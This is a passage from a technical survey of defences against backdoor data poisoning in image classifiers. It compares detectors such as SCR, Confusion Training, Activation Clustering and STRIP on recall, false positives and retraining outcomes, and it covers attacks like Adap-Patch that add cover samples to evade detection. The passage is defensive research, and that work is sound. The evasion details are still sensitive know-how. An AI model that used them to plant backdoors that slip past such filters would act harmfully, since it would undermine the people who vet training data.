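A fixed cut-off on the score lets the number of flagged samples vary with the amount of poison, but it works only if a given score means the same thing across datasets. Ordinary training loss is a poor basis for such a cut-off because some clean samples have a loss as low as the poisoned ones. HARVEY's training pushes most samples towards one end or the other of a fixed range, so its cut-off can be the midpoint, C/2.

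Confusion Training flags a sample if the network's top prediction still matches the label, so it needs no numerical cut-off. This test is looser than HARVEY's cut-off of 0.5, because among ten classes a label can be the top prediction with a probability just above 0.1. The false positive rate depends on how much the training has reduced the network's accuracy on the real task. When Qi and colleagues cut the number of trusted images from 2,000 to 250, the same rule flagged 12.5% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 instead of 2.2%.

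### Fitting two groups

A defender can instead fit two groups to the data and flag one of them. For example, a two-component Gaussian mixture describes the data as a blend of two bell-shaped clusters and estimates their positions and sizes, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate. But the fit returns two groups even when every image is clean, so the defender has to test whether the groups are really distinct.

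Qi and colleagues run such a test on each class. They reduce the images' representations to two dimensions and describe them in two ways. One description uses a single Gaussian for the whole class. The other uses separate Gaussians for the images whose labels the network still predicts and for those whose labels it doesn't. They then calculate

L = (likelihood with two groups / likelihood with one group)^(1/n)

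where n is the number of images in the class. The class is suspicious if L exceeds 2, meaning that the two-group description makes a typical image more than twice as likely.

Activation Clustering, the 2018 method, uses a simpler safeguard. It divides each class into two clusters and, in its usual setting, flags the smaller one only if it contains less than 35% of the class. This assumes that poisoned images are a clear minority within the target class, which may be false even when they are a small part of the dataset. If the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset, its poisoned fraction after the attack is

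π / (q + π)

For CIFAR-10, q is 10%, so a third of the target class is poisoned at a poison rate of 5%, and half is poisoned at 10%. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both rates with BadNets. Recall was 96% at the 5% rate. At the 10% rate, the method flagged no images in any of five runs, although the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The likely reason is the 35% limit, which the formula shows is passed at a poison rate of about 5.4%. However, Tamang didn't check whether the unflagged clusters matched the poison.

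### Calibrating on trusted samples

A defender with a clean reference set can score the trusted samples and place the cut-off just beyond them. Yang and colleagues do this in their detector, SCR, with a separate cut-off for each class:

cut-off = m + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the trusted scores, and n is the number of trusted samples. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating m and s from few samples. Yang and colleagues choose t so that about 1% of clean samples should exceed the cut-off if the scores are roughly normal. With 30 trusted images per class, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

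The 1% target assumes that clean suspect samples score like trusted ones, but with SCR they don't. SCR measures how far each sample departs from what trusted images can explain, in a direction shared by many samples in the class. It finds that direction from the suspect samples themselves, so in a clean class it can pick up chance patterns that the trusted images don't share. The suspect samples then score too high.

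### Screening by class

SCR limits the damage by looking for the target class first and filtering only there. If the attack has one target class, all the poisoned samples have its label, so the filter can leave every other class alone. SCR measures the strength of the shared departure in each class, U, and calculates

Z = (U − median U) / median distance from the median

with both medians taken over all classes. It filters only classes with Z above 10.

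Yang and colleagues also tested SCR without this step. The table gives average recall, then the average false positive rate.

| Dataset | With class screening | Without class screening |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.81% / 47.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.87% / 56.22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.81% / 0.23% | 99.81% / 63.03% |

Recall hardly changed, but a cut-off meant to flag 1% of clean samples flagged about half of them.

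Screening confines these errors to the target class but doesn't remove them. On CIFAR-10, that class contains about a tenth of the clean images. If all the false positives come from it, an overall false positive rate of 1.96% means SCR flags about 20% of its clean images. The same calculation gives about 43% on CIFAR-100 and 46% on Tiny-ImageNet. The overall rates are lower on those datasets because each class is a smaller share of the data.

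As with Confusion Training, screening can miss the target class. SCAn, which looks for classes whose representations form two groups, missed the target class in seven of Yang and colleagues' 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other five, it caught 90% to 100% of the poison with no false positives. SPECTRE, a successor to Spectral Signatures, reduces this risk by filtering the more suspicious half of the classes. For the attacks with 150 poisoned images, its false positive rate was 2.0%, about half that of Spectral Signatures.

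SCR's screening can fail when there are several target classes, because its score compares each class with the others. Suppose U is about 1 in clean classes, typically varying by 0.1, and 3 in target classes. With one target among ten classes, the target's Z is about 20. With five targets, the median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so Z is about 1 for each target and SCR keeps every image. SCR could still detect two or three targets. Yang and colleagues assume a single target class and leave attacks with several targets for future work.

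Confusion Training's likelihood test doesn't have this weakness because it evaluates each class separately. One attack shifts every triggered image to the next class, so all ten classes are targets. The test still caught most of the poison from that attack and flagged only 2.2% of the clean images.

### False alarms on an unpoisoned dataset

Since the dataset may contain no poison, a filter also needs a test on clean data. Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, three times each. The table gives the average share of images flagged.

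| Detector | Decision rule | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Set number from every class | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| SPECTRE | Set number from half of the classes | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| STRIP | Cut-off set for 10% false positives | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| SentiNet | Cut-off set for 5% false positives | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Activation Clustering | Smaller cluster, if under 35% of its class | 3.5% | 7.1% |
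| SCAn | Fixed cut-off on a score for each class | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Frequency | Ready-made classifier of image frequencies | 0.8% | 34.4% |
| Confusion Training | Class screening, then label test | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The first four rules discard data even when none of it is poisoned. Spectral Signatures removes 15% of CIFAR-10, or 750 images per class, which is the number its rule removes when the defender expects 500 poisoned images. The Frequency classifier's results show that a rule can work on one dataset and fail badly on another.

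The detectors that screen classes can in principle leave a clean dataset intact. SCR found no suspicious class in clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and removed nothing. SCAn and Confusion Training still flagged 2% to 3% of the images.

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between runs. In September 2026, Tamang reported training the same small network on clean CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seed, and applying Activation Clustering each time. The method flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another (3.46% and 3.00% of the dataset), and none in the other three, for an average of 1.3%. On a set of chest X-rays, it flagged nothing in any of the five clean runs.

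Tamang couldn't explain the difference but suggests that some networks may separate near-duplicates or visual subgroups within a class. Because of the 35% limit, a small difference in cluster size between runs could then cause a large difference in false positives. The 1,731 images equal 34.6% of a 5,000-image class, so a single cluster just under the limit could account for all of them. A slightly larger cluster would have exceeded the limit and produced no false positives.

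Recall can vary just as sharply. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Activation Clustering caught an average of 65.6% of the poisoned samples in the Blend attack, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points over three runs. Two runs at about 98% and one at zero would give those figures.

### Repeating runs and requiring agreement

A defender can repeat the detector with different seeds and delete only the samples that every run flags. If each run on clean data has a 40% chance of a false alarm, as Tamang's five runs suggest, three independent runs will all give false alarms only 6.4% of the time. A majority vote helps much less, since at least two of the three will give false alarms 35% of the time. Five runs are too few to estimate the 40% well. Even when every run gives a false alarm, the runs may flag different images, which would reduce the number deleted.

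Removing only the samples that all three runs flag can also lower recall. If one of the three runs finds no poison, as may have happened with Blend, none of the poison is removed. Repeating the runs also can't correct a consistent failure, such as Confusion Training's zero recall on Adaptive-Blend in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Requiring two detectors to agree has a similar drawback. In one of Tamang's runs on the chest X-rays, with a 5% poison rate, Activation Clustering flagged all 235 poisoned images and no clean ones. Tamang then required each flagged image to also rank in the top 10% of its class by Spectral Signatures' score. Recall fell to 61.7%, with no gain in precision. The target class had 1,449 images, so the combined rule could catch at most 145. The combined rule also didn't eliminate the false alarms on clean CIFAR-10, where some images met both conditions in each of the two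 affected runs.

Requiring runs to agree on the suspicious class may be safer than requiring them to agree on each image. A real backdoor should make the same target class look suspicious in most runs, and the defender can then examine the images flagged in that class. A subgroup of clean images, such as seaplanes among the airplanes, could also be flagged in run after run, so it is worth looking at some of the flagged images before deleting them.

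## What false positives and missed samples cost

A missed sample can leave the backdoor in the model, while a false positive removes a clean image the model could have learned from. Recall is a share of the poisoned samples and the false positive rate is a share of the clean ones, and the two groups differ greatly in size. A defender therefore also needs the poison rate to work out what share of the flagged images are poisoned.

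### Precision at low poison rates

Let π be the poison rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The filter correctly flags a share πR of the dataset and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a filter with 99% recall and a 2% false positive rate on 50,000 images.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
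|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,950 | 900 | 85% |
| 1% | 495 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.3% | 149 | 997 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 4.7% |

The filter is equally good in every row. The number of clean images it flags hardly changes, while the number of poisoned images falls by a factor of 100.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio. For every clean image the filter flags, it flags

π/(1 − π) × R/F

poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 1%, this is 1/99 × 99/2, or one poisoned image for every two clean ones. Improving recall does little for precision, because R is already close to its maximum of 1. Raising it from 90% to 99% in this example lifts precision from 31% to 33%, whereas halving the false positive rate lifts it to 50%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the flagged images were poisoned.

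SCR, the detector that compares each sample with trusted images of its class, has some of the best published results. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a 1% poison rate, Yang and colleagues report a recall of 98.20% and a false positive rate of 1.02%. SCR therefore flagged about 491 of the 500 poisoned images and 505 of the 49,500 clean ones, so its precision, the share of flagged images that were poisoned, was 49%. Across their 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, recall was at least 98%, but precision calculated this way ranged from 22% for Adaptive-Blend to 88% for COMBAT, a clean-label attack that poisoned 5% of the dataset.

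Some papers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses F1 for a balanced evaluation, because a method should do well on both precision and recall. Swapping the precision and recall values doesn't change F1, but it does change the consequences. On BadNets, HARVEY had 100% recall and 56% precision, for an F1 of 72%. The backdoor was gone after retraining. A filter with 56% recall and 100% precision would have the same F1 but leave about 2,200 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the dataset.

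### How many missed samples keep a backdoor alive

Qi and colleagues ran each detector, retrained a network on the remaining samples and measured how often the attack still worked, so their results relate recall to attack success. Their Blend attack on GTSRB poisoned 1% of the 39,211 traffic-sign images, or about 392. The numbers of missed images below are calculated from average recall over three runs.

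| Detector | Recall | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 392 | 98.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 93.7% | 25 | 72.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 95.6% | 17 | 71.8% |
| SCAn | 95.5% | 18 | 37.0% |
| SPECTRE | 98.7% | 5 | 14.6% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 0 | 1.4% |

Five missed images in a dataset of more than 39,000 were enough for the attack to work about one time in seven. Activation Clustering and SCAn had almost the same recall, yet the attack succeeded twice as often after one as after the other. Part of this difference may be chance, because the standard deviation for SCAn was 18 points. The two detectors may also have missed different images, some more useful to the attacker than others.

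Adap-Patch, another attack on the same dataset, uses small patches and adds cover samples to evade detection. Confusion Training found 94.2% of the poisoned images, a lower recall than SCAn's on Blend, but the attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time after retraining. The poison rate was 0.3%, or about 118 images, so the filter missed about seven. The attack was also weak before filtering, with a success rate of 53.4%.

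The number of poisoned images left and the strength of the trigger are therefore more informative than the percentage caught. Results on CIFAR-10 show this more clearly because the attacks there were strong before filtering.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Detector | Recall | Left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 150 | Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 12 | 7.3% |
| Blend | 150 | Frequency | 90.7% | 14 | 33.7% |
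| Adap-Patch | 150 | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 33 | 1.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | Frequency | 65.3% | 52 | 98.5% |
| WaNet | 2,500 | SCAn | 87.7% | 308 | 2.0% |

Fourteen Blend images did more damage than 308 WaNet images. WaNet's slight warp is hard to learn, and Qi and colleagues found that the attack fails on CIFAR-10 when fewer than 1,000 images (2% of the data) are poisoned. A filter can therefore miss hundreds of WaNet samples and still stop the attack.

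Adap-Patch was harmless with 33 images remaining but almost always succeeded with 52. Its cover samples may explain this abrupt change. SPECTRE looks for outliers among images with the same label, so it probably left most of the 150 cover samples in place, and from these the network learned that the patches usually come with a correct label. Frequency examines only the image, so it can't distinguish cover samples from poisoned ones and probably removed both. If so, it removed samples that the attacker had added to hide the attack, which made the patches a more reliable sign of the target class.

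Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful if its recall exceeds 80%, and a defence as successful if attack success falls below 20%. Methods often meet only one of these standards. On the GTSRB Blend attack, Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SCAn all exceed 80% recall, but attack success remains at 20% or more. SPECTRE brings attack success below 20% on Adap-Patch even though its recall is no higher than 80%. A defender should retrain and test against known triggers where possible, since recall on a different attack is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will survive.

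### How much accuracy false positives cost

In Qi and colleagues' test with 250 trusted images instead of the usual 2,000, Confusion Training flagged between 2.0% and 21.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack. The worst case was Adaptive-Blend, for which it discarded about 10,700 clean images to catch 139 poisoned ones, a precision of 1.3%. The defence still worked for the model's owner, because after retraining the attack success rate was 2.1% and the network's accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.0% without a defence and 92.8% after filtering with 2,000 trusted images.

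Qi and colleagues conclude that a high false positive rate may be tolerable on large datasets. They cite dataset pruning research showing that a network can remain accurate when much of its training data is removed. For example, if a dataset has many similar images of a frog sitting on a leaf, removing some of them has little effect on what the network learns.

However, the number of lost images predicts the damage poorly. Qi and colleagues also ran the detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where every flagged image is a false positive, and retrained networks on the remaining images.

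| Detector | Images flagged | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% |
| Frequency | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| Confusion Training, 2,000 trusted images | 2.2% | 92.2% |
| Activation Clustering | 3.5% | 91.6% |
| SentiNet | 5.0% | 93.4% |
| STRIP | 10.3% | 92.8% |
| Confusion Training, 250 trusted images | 12.5% | 92.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 91.3% |

STRIP removed three times as many images as Activation Clustering but did half as much harm. It removes images whose predictions change little when other images are overlaid on them, and these are probably easy, typical examples that add little to training. Activation Clustering removes a whole cluster of similar images from a class, so one kind of image may disappear almost entirely.

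Discarding clean images also hurts accuracy more when the losses are concentrated in a few classes. Against WaNet, Spectral Signatures discarded 48.0% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, spread over all ten classes, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. SPECTRE discarded only 22.7%, all from five classes, and accuracy also fell to 87.4%. A network trained after five classes have lost about half their images is probably biased toward predicting the other five.

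### Losses that average accuracy hides

Detectors that screen by class put nearly all their false positives in the target class. If accuracy in one class drops by ten points, overall accuracy drops by only one point in a dataset with ten equally sized classes, and by 0.05 points in a dataset with 200.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring accuracy on the target class separately. They removed the images SCR had flagged and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they trained one network after removing exactly the poisoned images and another on the original, unpoisoned dataset. They also ran a control in which they removed as many images from each class as SCR had, but at random. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then accuracy on the target class.

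| Dataset | Perfect removal | SCR | Random removal | Unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.87% / 95.26% | 94.61% / 92.95% | 94.58% / 92.55% | 94.97% / 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.62% / 89.89% | 74.75% / 86.33% | 74.34% / 74.78% | 74.54% / 87.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.98% / 88.22% | 63.11% / 85.78% | 62.87% / 67.56% | 62.96% / 82.00% |

On CIFAR-10, SCR's overall accuracy was only 0.26 points below that of perfect removal, but its accuracy on the target class was 2.31 points lower. The target class is one tenth of the test set, so it accounts for about 0.23 points of the overall difference. On CIFAR-100, SCR was 3.56 points worse on the target class but slightly better overall, so anyone who checked only overall accuracy would miss the harm to that class.

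The clean images SCR removed may not fully explain these gaps. In the last column, training on the full, unpoisoned CIFAR-10 gave 92.80% on the target class, below SCR's result and well below that of perfect removal, although no clean image was missing. Class balance may explain some of this. A dirty-label attacker takes images from other classes, so after perfect removal the target class makes up a slightly larger share of the data, and the network may predict it more often. Chance also plays a part. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

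The random control also doesn't show whether SCR's false positives are more valuable than the average clean image. In the BadNets example, SCR removed 996 images, of which 505 were clean. If the target class contained 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, removing 996 at random would delete about 905 clean images and leave most of the poison. A fairer control would delete all the poison and 505 clean images chosen at random.

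The attack success rate also suggests that SCR changed how the network treats the target class. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.54% after SCR, lower than the 1.11% after perfect removal. SCR can't have removed more poison than a perfect filter, so its network probably predicts "airplane" less often, including for frog images with the trigger that it would otherwise have misclassified by accident. A very low attack success rate can therefore result from losing clean data.

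### Typical images, rare images and minorities

Different scores wrongly flag different clean images. An early-loss filter removes easy images, which usually have near-equivalents elsewhere in the dataset. Telltale removes some difficult images, and while some of these may be mislabelled or too blurred to be useful, others may be rare examples that the remaining data can't replace.

SCR poses a particular risk to minorities within a class because it reconstructs each image's internal representation from those of the trusted images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a limited reference set can leave harmless variation unexplained. If 2% of the airplanes are seaplanes, a random set of 30 trusted airplanes has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing none. In that case, the seaplanes in the dataset would be hard to reconstruct, and they would all differ from the trusted images in a similar way,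 much as poisoned images do.

Losing a small subgroup would barely lower accuracy, even on the target class. If the filter removed all 100 seaplanes from the training set and the network then misclassified all 20 in the test set, accuracy would fall by two points for airplanes and by 0.2 points overall. In a medical or road-safety system, the subgroup could be the patients or signs that matter most. A defender can check the flagged images for a common subject and test the retrained model on subgroups known in advance.

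### Choosing an operating point

A stricter cut-off flags fewer images and misses more poison. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes a similar choice for accidental labelling errors as setting a budget b, the share of the dataset that the detector flags and a specialist then relabels. It compares detectors by how many errors remain at each budget. If a share π of the labels is wrong, a perfect ranking leaves a share π − b of the labels wrong until the budget reaches π, while a random ranking leaves π(1 − b).

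With accidental errors, each one that remains does a little more harm. A backdoor behaves differently, because removing 60 of 150 poisoned images may achieve nothing and removing another 60 may defeat the attack. The defender needs to estimate the chance that the backdoor survives, s, and can then compare cut-offs by their expected cost:

expected cost = (clean images removed × cost per image) + (q × s × cost of a working backdoor)

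q is the probability that someone has poisoned the dataset. The numbers in this example are invented. The dataset has 50,000 images, and an attacker would poison 500 of them. Losing a clean image does 1 unit of harm, and deploying a backdoored model does 1,000,000.

| Cut-off | Clean images removed | Poison left | s | Cost if q = 0.01% | Cost if q = 1% | Cost if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
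| Strict | 100 | 50 | 60% | 160 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Medium | 500 | 10 | 10% | 510 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 1 | 1% | 5,001 | 5,100 | 6,000 |

The strict cut-off is best when q, the probability of an attack, is below 0.08%, the medium one when it is between 0.08% and 5%, and the loose one when it is above 5%. A company that photographs its own products could therefore reasonably use a stricter cut-off than one that collects images from strangers on the internet, even if both use the same detector.

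In practice, the defender has to guess q and s. They can estimate s by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the dataset, filtering it at several cut-offs and retraining, although a real attacker may use a trigger that is harder to find. The harm from removing a clean image also varies, since losing one of a hundred seaplane images matters less than losing the only one left. A simpler approach is to maximise recall within a fixed limit on the false positive rate, which is how Qi and colleagues define the best detector. This suits a defender who knows how much clean data the model can do without but can't quantify the harm a backdoor would cause.

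### Alternatives to deletion

A defender can have people review the flagged images instead of deleting them all. In the first table's 1% case, a reviewer would face 1,485 images, a third of them poisoned, instead of 50,000. If the attack is visible, a random sample of 20 would probably be enough to discover it, since it would contain at least one poisoned image more than 99.9% of the time. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a sample of 20 would contain no poisoned images 38% of the time, and the reviewer would have to check about 100 for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

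Review works best on dirty-label attacks, where the reviewer can see that a frog is labelled "airplane" even if the trigger is invisible. Correcting the label can be better than deleting the image, because a patched frog labelled "frog" acts as a cover sample and teaches the network to ignore the patch. With a clean-label attack, the reviewer sees an airplane correctly labelled "airplane" and may return it to the training set. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes that a specialist will correct every flagged sample, but that doesn't help when the label is already correct.

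Another option is to keep the flagged images and discard only their labels. The network can still learn visual features from them, so false positives do less harm. DBD treats half of the dataset this way. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, its average accuracy with ResNet18 was 91.5%, only 2.3 points below that of an undefended network, even though most of the images that lost their labels were clean. With the much smaller WideResNet-16-1, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 69.3%, so the approach seems to need a network with enough capacity. Training also takes longer, as it did with HARVEY's version.

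Software can also replace the labels automatically. Li and colleagues compared several uses of the images that ABL isolates, testing each against BadNets at a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success after each one.

| Treatment of the isolated images | 20% of dataset isolated | 1% of dataset isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them and retrain | 11.2% | 100% |
| Relabel them with a model trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
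| Shuffle their labels | 30.2% | 99.98% |
| Add noise to the images | 57.5% | 100% |
| Give them random labels | 75.1% | 99.9% |
| Unlearn them | – | 3.0% |

Relabelling did worse than deletion, probably because the model that supplied the new labels had learned some of the backdoor and again labelled some of the patched frogs as airplanes. It is harder to explain why shuffling the labels worked much better than assigning random ones. Shuffling keeps the same number of "airplane" labels in the isolated set, so it should break the link to the patch less thoroughly. These results cover only one attack, and small differences between the treatments are weak evidence.

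Only unlearning worked when 1% of the dataset was isolated. It also worked when Li and colleagues lowered the poison rate to 1%, with attack success between 0% and 13.4% across six attacks. But false positives do more harm in unlearning than in deletion, because unlearning trains the network to get clean images wrong instead of just leaving them out. Li and colleagues found that isolating more images lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, and they recommend isolating less than 5% of the dataset. A defender who plans to unlearn should therefore put precision first and choose a strict cut-off, even if the same detector would need a loose one for deletion.

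## How other filters work and compare

ABL, HARVEY and Confusion Training change how a network trains so that its losses reveal the poisoned samples. Most other filters train one network on the suspect data in the ordinary way and then examine how it handles each sample. A filter may measure the network's internal representation of the image, its reaction to a disturbance, the number of pixels it relies on, or the sample's distance from samples the defender trusts.

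### Unusual internal representations

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, before the last layer produces an answer. The network classifies both a clean airplane and a patched frog labelled "airplane" as airplanes, but it uses the wings for the first and the patch for the second, so their representations usually differ.

Spectral Signatures looks for this difference within each class. It subtracts the class's average representation m from each image's representation h, finds the direction v along which the results vary most, and gives each image the score

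(v · (h − m))²

It then removes the images with the highest scores. The method needs no trusted data, but the defender has to estimate how many images are poisoned.

The score works only if the trigger causes the largest variation in the class. Suppose poisoned images make up a share ε of the class, and the average poisoned and clean representations are a distance Δ apart. The trigger then adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean airplanes, this is 0.083Δ². With 50, it is only about 0.01Δ², and ordinary differences between airplanes, such as a background of sky or runway, may add more. Too much poison also makes the score less useful, because when poisoned images make up half of the class, the average lies midway between the two groups and both get similar scores.

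SPECTRE reduces the influence of ordinary variation. It estimates how clean images' representations vary, using statistics that tolerate some poisoned samples, and rescales the representations so that those of clean images vary equally in every direction. Extra variation in any direction then probably comes from the trigger. SPECTRE still needs the number of poisoned images as an input. Even when Yang and colleagues gave it that number and the target class, it found only 54% of WaNet's poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

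SCAn treats each representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as pose or lighting, and assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. It can therefore estimate that distribution from the whole dataset, then test whether two identities fit a class better than one. SCAn needs some clean samples but doesn't need to be given the poison rate. When it fails, it usually misses the target class.

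Beatrix multiplies the activities of each pair of features and compares the products with their usual range in trusted images of the same class. A patched frog might activate features for fur and for the patch, each at an ordinary strength, but in a combination that never occurs in clean airplanes. A representation with 512 features has more than 131,000 such pairs, and 30 trusted images per class may be too few to establish a normal range for all of them. With that number, Beatrix detected 88% of the ISSBA images on CIFAR-10 but only 6% on CIFAR-100, both at a 5% poison rate.

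Activation Clustering needs neither trusted data nor the exact poison rate. Chen and colleagues reduce the representations in each class to ten dimensions and split them with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearer of two centres and moving the centres, until the groups stop changing. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

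Chen and colleagues' most reliable test for a poisoned cluster is to train a new network without that cluster, then use it to classify the images left out. The new network should recognise clean airplanes as airplanes and patched frogs as frogs. They divide the number of images that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and a ratio below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes from three datasets, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

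Each test requires training another network, and it should fail on clean-label attacks because the new network would still classify a patched airplane as an airplane. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation but is less reliable. Two of Chen and colleagues' unpoisoned digit classes split 70 to 30, so the usual 35% limit would have flagged the smaller cluster in each.

### Reactions to a disturbance

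STRIP overlays trusted images on the image under test and calculates the entropy of each prediction:

−Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and 3.3 when it spreads its prediction evenly over ten. A low average means the overlays barely change the prediction, so STRIP flags the image. STRIP needs a small trusted set, which it also uses to set the cut-off, but it doesn't need to know the poison rate.

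STRIP fails when the overlays destroy the trigger. *PSBD* reports that on CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 100% of the samples poisoned by BadNets but only 5% of those poisoned by WaNet. In the WaNet test it also flagged 10% of the clean images, a higher rate than for the warped ones.

PSBD disturbs the network instead of the image. Its tool is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's internal signals. It compares the network's confidence in its original prediction c with the average confidence over three runs with dropout:

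score = P_c(without dropout) − average P_c(with dropout)

If dropout lowers the model's confidence on a clean frog image from 0.98 to 0.10, the score is 0.88. If it lowers the confidence on a patched frog image from 0.99 to 0.97, the score is 0.02, and PSBD flags the image. The defender needs a set of trusted images but not their labels. PSBD uses this set to choose a dropout rate that changes about 80% of predictions on clean images, and sets the cut-off at the 25th percentile of the trusted images' scores.

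This cut-off produces many false positives. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PSBD found 99.4% of the poisoned images but also flagged 13.6% of the clean ones, averaged over seven attacks. Many of those clean images probably came from the target class. When dropout changed the prediction for a clean image, the new prediction was almost always the target class, so a clean image already in that class would tend to keep its prediction and look poisoned.

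Zhao and Lao, in *UltraClean*, make the opposite assumption: that a disturbance will affect poisoned images more than clean ones. They remove fine noise from each image in two ways. One copy replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and the other with a weighted average of pixels from similar-looking areas. The score adds up how far the network's output probabilities move:

‖f(x) − f(x₁)‖₁ + ‖f(x) − f(x₂)‖₁

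Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image, x₁ and x₂ are the two copies, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Denoising a patched frog may damage the patch and change the output from "airplane" to "frog". UltraClean removes the highest-scoring images, up to a fixed share of the dataset. It needs no trusted samples, but the defender has to guess what share to remove, and a smooth trigger could survive the denoising.

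STRIP and PSBD flag the most stable images, while UltraClean flags the least stable. Either approach can work, depending on whether the disturbance leaves the trigger intact, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. D-ST has the same problem with its rotations.

### Reliance on a few pixels

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, measure how little of an image the network needs to give the same output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, learns a mask m for each image, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. It keeps pixels where the mask is near 1 and replaces the others with random noise:

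x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · noise

It then adjusts the mask to minimise

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m)

The first term keeps the network's output the same, the second makes the mask small, and TV(m) makes it smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. α and β set the balance between these terms. A small final mask means the network relied on very little of the image, so the method flags it.

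This works even for triggers that cover the whole picture. Huang and colleagues examined 11 attacks, eight of them with full-image triggers, and all produced small masks. They then used the masks to cut those eight triggers down to about 40% of the image, and the attacks still worked about as well. The network had apparently learned only the easiest part of each trigger.

Cognitive Distillation ranks a training set using one trained network and no trusted data, but it must solve an optimisation problem for every image. At a 5% poison rate, its average AUROC was 96.5%, compared with 83.6% for ABL's loss ranking and 82.6% for Activation Clustering. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

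Natural shortcuts can cause false positives. Huang and colleagues studied a network that predicted gender on a dataset of celebrity faces. Blond hair and heavy makeup were far more common in the images with the smallest masks than in the full dataset. A filter would discard such images although nobody had tampered with them. Huang and colleagues suggest examining them because they can reveal bias in the data.

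### Distance from trusted samples

SCR, Yang and colleagues' detector, removes ordinary variation from each image's representation before it looks for a trigger. It rebuilds the representation h from those of trusted images of the same class, h₁ to h_M, by choosing weights a₁ to a_M that minimise

‖h − Σ aⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the result is always a blend of trusted images. The λ term discourages SCR from relying on just a few of them. What the blend can't explain is the residual:

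r = h − Σ aⱼhⱼ

In a simple example, each representation has two numbers, the trusted airplanes are at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and λ = 0. A clean airplane at (2.5, 0) is a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, so its residual is zero. A poisoned image at (2.5, 2) gets the same weights and has a residual of (0, 2), which isolates the trigger's contribution.

A rare kind of airplane may also be hard to rebuild, so a large residual alone doesn't prove poisoning. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images share. It models the residuals in each class as two clouds of points, one centred on zero and one on an unknown shift u, and estimates u and the size of each cloud. An image's score is the length of its residual in the direction of u. The class screening and cut-off then determine which images to remove.

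Both the tailored blend and the shared direction improve recall. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the class average instead of a blend, average recall fell from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. When they scored images by the total length of the residual, recall fell to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 25.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

SCR needs one ordinary network and about 30 labelled trusted images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. It doesn't need the poison rate. Recall drops when each class has only a few trusted images, and the method assumes a single target class. SCR was much less sensitive to the choice of network than Confusion Training. With VGG16, which gave Confusion Training unstable results, SCR's average recall on CIFAR-10 was 99.1%.

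### RPP and its guarantees

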